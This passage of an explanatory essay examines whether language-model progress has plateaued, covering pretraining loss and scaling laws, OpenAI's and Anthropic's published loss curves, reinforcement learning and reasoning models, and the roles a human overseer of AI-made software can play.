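# Whether language-model progress has plateaued, and what follows for human understanding of AI-assisted work

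## What "plateau" and "human in the loop" can mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text and code by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on them. So do AI agents, which connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and let it carry out tasks that take many steps. In late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, some prominent researchers and commentators began to say that the models had stopped improving much. Others said that progress was speeding up. The argument has continued through 2026, partly because people often mean different quantities by "progress".

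A second argument concerns the people who use these systems. Governments, consultancies and AI companies recommend a "human in the loop", meaning someone who supervises the AI. The phrase is as vague as "plateau". It can describe an employee who clicks a button to approve a payment, or an engineer who could rebuild the payment software from scratch. Both arguments apply to work, especially software, that people will depend on for years after an AI has made it.

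### How developers make a language model and how people use it

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model learns from a very large corpus of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to make the right token a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this one simple process yields.

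Developers track pretraining by the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes calculating it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct next token, then averaging the results. Suppose the test text is "The invoice is due on Friday", and only the last three tokens are scored. If the model, given the words before each token, assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "due", 0.8 to "on" and 0.25 to "Friday", the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A better model might assign 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, for a lower loss of 0.44.

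A lower score is better, but the score can't reach zero, because nothing in the sentence rules out an invoice due on Monday. The text also has to be new to the model, or the model could score well by having memorized it. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so scores can be compared only between models tested on the same text.

After pretraining, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. In one kind of RL, the reward reflects people's preferences among answers. In another, a program checks the answer, which works well for mathematics and code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. He credits RL with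 teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. A company can therefore improve its product a good deal without changing the base model's loss.

The third use of computing power, called inference compute, comes when someone runs the finished model. A reasoning model, which has learned through RL to work through a problem in text before it answers, uses far more inference compute than a model that answers at once, and a user can use even more by running several attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. That shift is a large part of why "plateau" is ambiguous, because until then talking about better AI usually amounted to talking about bigger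 pretraining runs.

### Four claims behind one word

The narrowest claim is that extra computing power and data now improve pretraining results less than a scaling law predicts. A scaling law is a curve that developers fit to the losses of earlier runs and use to predict the loss of a larger run. The curve itself flattens as runs grow, so diminishing returns do not prove the claim; the measured loss has to be worse than the curve predicts. Public statements are seldom so exact. In late 2024, TIME reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once an ardent believer in scale, now thought that performance gains from bigger models had plateaued, which is a claim about performance rather than loss. The magazine also pointed out that people on every side had a stake in the question. Sutskever had just started a company with comparatively little funding and computing power,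 while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that failing to build more powerful models would be a deep failure for the company.

A claim that benchmark scores have plateaued is easier to verify but less informative. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Its scores can level off because models have stopped improving or because they already earn nearly all the marks.

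Most people who hear that AI has "hit a wall" take it as a claim about general capability, the range and difficulty of the tasks that the best models can do. Researchers estimate this by combining many tests into one index, or by the length of the tasks that models complete. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport begins with the diminishing returns that companies saw from pretraining after GPT-4 and then raises the larger worry in the title. The question is fair, but the slowdown in pretraining doesn't settle it, because RL and inference compute may go on raising capability. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, calls it a mistake to read Sutskever's remark as a ceiling on AI progress. The blog Strange Loop Canon likewise distinguishes a wall in pretraining or in evaluation methods from a wall in AI progress itself.

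Finally, someone may mean that AI has stopped becoming more useful in real work. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued for distinguishing usefulness from capability in an essay that Willison (2024) quoted at length in *Is AI progress slowing down?* They found the furious debate over a slowdown ironic because the link between capability and usefulness is so weak. A model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for people to stop supervising it. They gave the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. They also thought that application builders had left much of the existing capability unused. If so, AI could keep becoming more useful for years without better models.

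A hypothetical example shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. A company releases three models a year apart. Model B gets ten times the pretraining compute of Model A. Model C reuses B's base model, and the company spends its money on RL and longer reasoning instead. A wholesaler uses each model in turn to answer queries from suppliers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
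| Pretraining compute (A = 1) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss that the fitted curve predicts | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loss that the company measures | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Score on a school mathematics test | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Capability score from many tests, easy and hard | 100 | 104 | 125 |
| Supplier queries settled without staff | 30% | 31% | 31% |

The claim about pretraining is true here, since ten times the compute produced a fall of 0.03 when the curve had predicted 0.10. Scores on the mathematics test have also stopped rising. But general capability is still rising, since Model C does far better than Model B across the whole range of tests, on the same base model. At the wholesaler, usefulness has stalled because no model can open the suppliers' accounts and staff must finish most queries themselves. If the wholesaler then gives Model C access to the accounts, and the share of queries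 settled without staff climbs to 55%, usefulness has jumped even though the model hasn't changed.

This history is plausible. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

### A slower rate is not a stop

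Strictly, a plateau means that improvement in some stated quantity has fallen to near zero and stayed there. Much of what people have called a plateau is slower improvement. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, treats the two as separate scenarios, "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows", among the four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026). The Northlines, a newspaper that summarised the paper, says that under "Progress Stalls" the capabilities of the most advanced systems remain largely unchanged. Businesses keep spreading and adapting existing technology, and systems in 2030 still rely on people for detailed instructions, review and context.

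OpenAI's own loss figures illustrate the difference between slow progress and a plateau. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to them. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token by only about 2%, while a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. On a chart the earlier period looks nearly level, and someone who saw only those years might well have called it a plateau, although the loss was still falling slowly.

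Those were also the years in which models went from ChatGPT's first version to passing professional licensing exams in law and medicine. Later training accounts for part of that improvement, so the change in loss doesn't explain all of it, but a small yearly change in one measure is still a poor predictor of what users will notice. The word "lasting" matters as well. Willison summarized the mood in December 2024 as a sense that two years without a convincing leap since GPT-4 suggested the old recipe had stopped working. A two-year gap is some evidence that progress has stopped, but it is hard to distinguish from a pause until more models arrive.

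### What the human in the loop is there to do

Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* defines the term as AI systems that include human feedback or intervention as part of their operation, which covers almost any involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the role was to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning it was to give responses that could serve as training data. The user of an AI agent now has all three roles. Before AI agents were common, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) had already described, in *Humans in the Loop*, a "panoply of roles" that regulators may expect such a person to play.

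Four human roles matter to the question of how far people must understand AI-made work: approving an action, checking a result, having a working understanding of what was made, and being able to take over. A firm might have an AI agent write a program to pay its suppliers. Each night the program reads the invoices, shows a finance manager the list and the total, and sends the payments to the bank once the manager clicks "approve". Its one flaw is that if the bank takes more than thirty seconds to reply, it sends the payment again under a new reference number, and the bank treats it as a second payment. One night the manager reads a list of 200 genuine invoices with a correct total and approves it. The bank's computers are slow, and thirty suppliers are paid twice.

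The manager was in the loop in the strictest sense, because no money could move without the manager's click. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare such a person to a gate. If the program had paid at midnight unless the manager objected, the manager would have been what they call a switch, someone who can stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. The manager would not have found the flaw in either role, because the list was right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details, while one who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

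Checking is a different job. An accountant who compares the bank statement with the invoices will find the thirty duplicates, but only after the money has gone, so the check protects only later payments. The check must also rest on independent evidence. If the accountant instead reads the program's own log, and the log has one line per invoice, everything will seem to be in order. Baum and Laux also allow that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system or through it.

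The accountant may still not know why the payments doubled. Working understanding means knowing how the program works and why it is written as it is, well enough to change or judge it without the AI. An engineer with this understanding would connect the duplicate payments to the slow bank, see that a repeated payment must keep its original reference number, and look for other places where the same mistake could do harm.

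Being able to take over requires something different. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists manual control after a failure among overseers' tasks, which here would mean stopping the program and paying the suppliers another way. A treasurer with a login to the bank's website could do this by entering the payments by hand, without reading any code, but the engineer, who understands the program perfectly, could not do it without that login.

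One person may hold several of these roles, which is why *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats them as roles rather than individuals. The finance manager holds only one. The manager does not see the bank statement, cannot read the program and has no other way to pay anybody, yet the firm can truthfully tell an auditor that a human approves every payment. The European Union's AI Act requires more than human approval for high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to interpret a system's outputs, intervene and reverse those outputs. Baum and Laux also hold that being in the right position is not enough without the capacity, information and authority to use it.

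How much of the payment program the firm's staff need to understand today depends partly on who can repair it later. If better models will soon find and fix its flaws by themselves, the firm loses less by leaving the code unread. But if progress stops before then, people will have to make the repairs, and they will need to know how the program works.

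## Whether larger pretraining runs stopped paying off

Talk of a plateau in late 2024 began with reports that larger pretraining runs no longer produced much better models. Those reports could have meant that a run with ten times the computing power gave a worse result than the scaling laws predicted, or only that companies had stopped releasing models from such runs. Outsiders had little evidence to judge by because the companies kept most of their training losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in November and December 2026.

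### What the scaling laws predicted

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them then at OpenAI, trained a large number of language models of different sizes and compared their losses. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* they reported that the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05:

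loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Some of the trends in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper's first author, Jared Kaplan, is now at Anthropic.

The paper also included advice on how to allocate computing power. The computing power a run needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A company with ten times the computing power can therefore build a larger model, use more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into size, making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text.

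Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind, found that this was a poor split. After training more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the computing power should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and learn from about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. It beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

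Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also has a floor, the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and the corpus became. The part above the floor is the reducible loss. Suppose a company's model has a loss of 0.90, of which 0.50 is the floor, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.05.

| Computing power | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the run before |
|---|---|---|---|
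| 1 | 0.400 | 0.900 | |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.857 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.818 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.783 | 0.035 |

Using ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve the reducible loss, the company needs 2^20 times the computing power, or a little over a million times as much. If the first run in the table cost a million dollars, the second would cost ten million and the last about a billion, yet the last would lower the loss by less than the second did.

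The exponent depends on where the floor is set. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent of 0.05 without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted a high one, and their published constants imply that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss above the floor by about 30%, so halving it takes about ninety times the computing power. In both versions, each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and lowers the loss by less.

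This is why the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, counts returns as diminishing only when results fall short of the known power laws. In the table, the power law predicts a loss of 0.857 after a tenfold increase, so a higher loss, such as 0.885, would count as diminishing returns.

In 2023, OpenAI could still accurately predict the result of a large pretraining run. Its GPT-4 technical report describes forecasting the model's final loss on the company's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If GPT-4 had done worse than forecast, that would not have shown that scaling had reached a limit, because the engineers might have made a mistake or chosen their data badly. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power, and the difference in their performance came entirely from how it divided that power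 between model size and training data.

### What people knew in late 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI employees who had used or tested the company's next large model, code-named Orion, said it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some thought it was no more reliable than its predecessor at certain tasks, including coding. Four days later, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said that Orion had disappointed OpenAI and that an upcoming version of Gemini had disappointed Google. They also said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule and that its improvement over the previous model was smaller than expected given its size and cost.

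These people had seen the models or worked with others who had, so their disappointment deserves some weight. But they were comparing answers and test scores with what they had hoped for. Neither story reported a loss, a fitted curve or an amount of computing power, and without those nobody could tell whether a scaling law had failed.

Sutskever, who made his remark about a plateau to Reuters, was the best-known source to speak on the record. He had firsthand knowledge of OpenAI's earlier runs, but he left in May 2024 and had no such knowledge of the runs at Google or Anthropic.

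In December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it" would end. His reason, which did not depend on inside knowledge, was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel. The Chinchilla result makes this worry more pressing, because it means a company can't make good use of more chips without more text.

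Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that stock is enough to train a model of 15 trillion parameters, which would take over a thousand times the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. The total supply of text therefore can't have held back the runs of 2024, although good text on a given subject, or text that a company could obtain, may have run short much sooner.

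Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by saying "there is no wall". He was in a position to know how Orion had done, but he also had a commercial reason to say so. Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released, is just as hard to interpret. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported in December 2024 that the model had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had found it more useful for training smaller models than for selling. Dario Amodei later denied that any larger model had played a part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Anthropic was selling. A company may shelve a large model because the run failed or because the model costs too much to operate, and outsiders can't tell which.

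### GPT-4.5, a disappointing product and a successful run

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, had early access and took the version number to mean about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to pinpoint. When his followers voted on unlabeled pairs of answers from the two models, they preferred GPT-4's answer in four cases out of five. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, then the company's standard model, for 57% of everyday queries and 63% of professional ones.

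That was a small advantage for the price. Developers paid 30 times as much as for GPT-4o for each token they sent to the model, and 15 times as much for each token it produced. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months, and many people took the episode as proof that the November reports were right.

OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on internal code that had been kept out of the training data, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a news item from a company that sells tools for tracking training runs. OpenAI put little weight on public benchmarks because a model's internet training data may already contain the questions. In an OpenAI podcast in April 2025, Alex Paino, a researcher who had worked on the run, said that GPT-4.5 had reached its target of ten times GPT-4's effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power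 that older methods would have needed to produce the same result, so it also counts improvements in method.

The customers and the engineers could both be right. In the worked example, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.043, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 4%. A run can match its forecast exactly and still produce a model that most people would struggle to tell from the old one after a few questions.

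### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Outsiders could not check Paino's account until Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki wrote that publication would give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants companies to use loss when they agree on limits to development. The figures cover 13 base models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, and the most recent models are below 0.8.

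Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures, but almost all of the improvement in the slow period before February 2026 came at the very beginning. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by 0.07 or 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, was already about 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little difference there is between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and dates the new improvement from GPT-5.3. "Plateau" is a fair word for the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even in the strict sense, at least for this quantity and this company.

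GPT-4.5 is the exception. It was the only much larger base model that OpenAI released in those three years, and it did lower the loss. The company's main line of models didn't catch up until 2026, with GPT-5.5, which scores about the same. In between, OpenAI kept selling models whose base was hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting text. This fits much better with OpenAI being able to lower the loss but not finding the result worth selling than with larger runs having stopped working.

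There are good commercial reasons for such a choice. Every token costs more to produce with a larger model, and a reasoning model may produce thousands of them before it answers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention that leading developers now overtrain their models by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum, meaning they use far more text than the rule recommends for a model of that size. A bigger model trained with the same computing power would reach a lower loss, but the smaller one is cheaper to put through RL and to run for customers. Loss can therefore stay flat for several years because companies use their gains to reduce running costs.

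Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as support for what he had been saying throughout 2025, that pretraining had become boring but was not plateauing. He is clearly right about 2026, but the chart gives him less support for the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, unless he means that pretraining could have improved if OpenAI had pushed it. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates. Raschka says he would love to see them plotted against training compute, which is the chart one would need to test a scaling law.

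Whether the scaling law held depends on how much computing power OpenAI's recent runs used, and that figure is missing. As a rough calculation, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 takes about 13 times the computing power. If the recent runs used about 13 times as much as GPT-4, the law held. If they used less, the company had found better methods or better data. If they used a hundred times as much, the results were worse than the law predicts. The true exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from 0.05, which would change the factor of 13, but the answer would still depend on the missing figure.

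Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises METR's analysis of it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is smaller than at OpenAI, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. METR has also widened its estimate of OpenAI's speed-up from about seven times to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

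### Why the companies' losses are not on one scale

The two curves can't show which company's models predict text better, because the companies used different test texts.

A model's loss per token also depends on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 900. If the two companies' models predict the whole file equally well, each might have a total negative log probability of 900. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the first model a loss of 0.90 and the second a loss of 1.00. The second model's loss is higher only because its tokens hold more text on average.

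This can also distort comparisons within one company. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a newer one for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer generally cuts text into fewer, longer pieces. If it produces 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, an uncorrected loss would be about 0.05 too high compared with GPT-4's, which is about two years of progress at the rate of METR's first line. The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may therefore hide some real improvement. The later fall is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI would have had to switch again, to a tokenizer that makes shorter pieces.

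### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out text. The content of that sample is a bigger concern than its size. Every model was tested on the same passages, so an unusually hard passage counts against all of them. But a small sample of one company's code can favour some models over others, because a model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, will do better on the test without being better at predicting text in general. Raschka gives choosing the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the dull work that may still improve pretraining.

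The fall in loss is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful. Anthropic, using a different test text, also saw its loss fall faster in 2026, which is evidence against a pure artefact. However, Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break in trend at the same date, although METR would have expected one if loss reflects some aspects of intelligence. Three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would let test results and loss move separately.

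If the jump is real, the least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that mostly public information is enough to explain the jump. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then a model code-named Spud arrived in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then make a few larger runs, perhaps overlapping, with computing power it had already bought. gw does not claim to have proved this and calls it the null hypothesis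 to beat.

The account fits the timing well and explains why the change was sharper at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where the loss had been falling all along and there was less to catch up on. But it rests on an executive's remark and on what people in the industry believe about OpenAI's failed runs. It also credits both better methods and larger runs, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed without knowing how much computing power was used for each model.

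Better data could have lowered the loss without larger runs. Patel and Han tried to measure how much data had helped in the past. They took a published model recipe and a public training dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they thought comparing losses on a fixed text would be unfair when the training texts differed. They found that better data over the period helped as much as multiplying computing power by 12.0, and better model design as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

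The 2019 training corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were drawing on scrapes of the whole internet and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. The biggest of Patel and Han's runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, about one two-millionth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. A small model has little capacity, so its trainers must choose its text carefully, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on model design. They think it mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because it kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and experiments with small models can't detect that benefit. Patel and Han's comparison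 stops in 2025 and covers only public methods, so better data is a plausible but unproven cause of OpenAI's fall in 2026.

It also makes Sutskever's worry about data more precise. If most of the gains came from collecting and filtering text, they could stop once companies have filtered the whole internet well, unless synthetic text written by models can take its place. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, though they see no particular reason to expect it to fail. The fall in loss during 2026 suggests that the leading companies had not yet reached this limit, whatever data they were using.

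The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. Data work would suit them. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training on one mixture after another and keeping what works. But the published curves contain no direct evidence that this happened. If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect a more gradual change, and one of similar size at Anthropic, whose researchers also have strong models. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, which would put the larger effect after the fall that OpenAI has published. AI tools may well have shortened the work in 2026 without being the reason for the break.

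The next few base models should help distinguish these explanations. A company that is catching up improves quickly, then slows once it has used its stored-up ideas and spare chips. If AI keeps accelerating research, the loss should continue to fall at the new rate or faster. OpenAI's chart includes one unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit, and Mowshowitz points to a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. If OpenAI was catching up, it had not finished by November 2026.

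### Which part of the 2024 claim held

The people who spoke of a plateau at OpenAI were partly right. The base models in its main products hardly improved at predicting the company's code between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, unless the change of tokenizer hides some progress. This stagnation ended in early 2026. But the sources of November 2024 were talking about Orion, released as GPT-4.5, which is the one model in that period whose loss clearly fell. They were right that it would disappoint as a product, but if they concluded that a larger run no longer produced a better base model, they were mistaken.

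The claim has little support in Anthropic's case. Claude 3.5 Opus may have disappointed, but the company's models' loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's barely changed. Google had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz called on it to do so at the end of November 2026, so the report about Gemini remains unconfirmed. It also remains unknown whether any of the three companies' models ever performed worse than its own scaling law predicted, because neither published curve gives the computing power used for each model.

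Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in its flat years, from 2023 to late 2025, came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

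## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added

If Mowshowitz is right, most of the improvement people noticed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from work OpenAI did after pretraining. Companies had used reinforcement learning since before ChatGPT, mainly to train models to give answers people liked. From 2024 they also used it heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, which produced the reasoning models.

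### How a model learns from answers that a program can check

Take the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both. Subtracting the 66 from each group leaves 267 and 134, or 401 in all. A common mistake is to subtract the 66 only once and answer 467.

A model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it makes 16 attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this number for its model R1-Zero, according to Stanford CS224R (2026), a university course on reinforcement learning. Four attempts end in 401 and twelve end in something else. A checking program ignores the reasoning and compares only the final answer of each attempt with the stored answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

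The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, does this with a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the successful attempts slightly more probable and those in the failures slightly less, and it limits how far one update can change a token's probability. On the next try at this problem, perhaps five or six attempts in 16 will succeed. The company repeats this over many thousands of problems.

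Because only the final answer counts, a useless remark in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the line that subtracted 66 twice. This evens out over many problems, since good habits, such as trying a formula on a small case, turn up more often in successful attempts. But learning this way is slow, because the model gets one mark for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. The essay *AI in 2025* quotes an estimate that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less from an hour of RL than from an hour of training on example answers.

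If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. RL of this kind therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

### Why computing power helps at the time of use

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To answer the divisibility question at once, it must do all the counting and subtracting before writing the first digit. But it can write down 333, 200 and 66 first and read them back, which makes each step easy. It can also try its method on the numbers from 1 to 30, find that the result is wrong, and start again. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search, because the model explores alternatives within its own text without a separate search program directing it. RL can lengthen reasoning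 without anyone asking for it, because if attempts that include a check succeed more often, RL makes checking more common. In R1-Zero's training, accuracy and response length rose together.

A user can also have a model attempt a problem several times. If the model solves the problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This helps only if something can pick out the right attempt. For code, a set of tests can do it. For a mathematics question whose answer nobody knows, the simplest method is a vote, which selects the most common answer. If 40% of attempts give the correct answer, 401, and no other answer gets more than 20%, 401 will usually win a vote among 64 attempts. But if the model most often gives the wrong answer, 467, more attempts make 467 more likely to win. Stanford CS224R gives the example of Minerva, an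 earlier mathematics model from Google, whose score on a standard test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting. The gain levelled off before 100 attempts.

### o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reports results on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and a learned scoring function that chose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The announcement also charts accuracy rising steadily with more RL and with more time spent thinking. Both charts show computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power again. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the amounts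 of computing power.

DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. It made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples before using RL. R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost about $294,000, on top of nearly $6 million for the base model's final training run. Other companies could now copy the method. o1 led Epoch AI's capability index for a little over three months, while GPT-4 had led for about a year.

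OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it the following April. Its best-known result came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had found o1's scores on it modest compared with its results in mathematics and programming contests. An early version of o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the computing power, it solved 87.5%.

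### Capability rose while pretraining loss stood still

The clearest evidence that these methods raised capability by themselves is Kaplan's comparison of the companies' pretraining losses with their scores on AECI. AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

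| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

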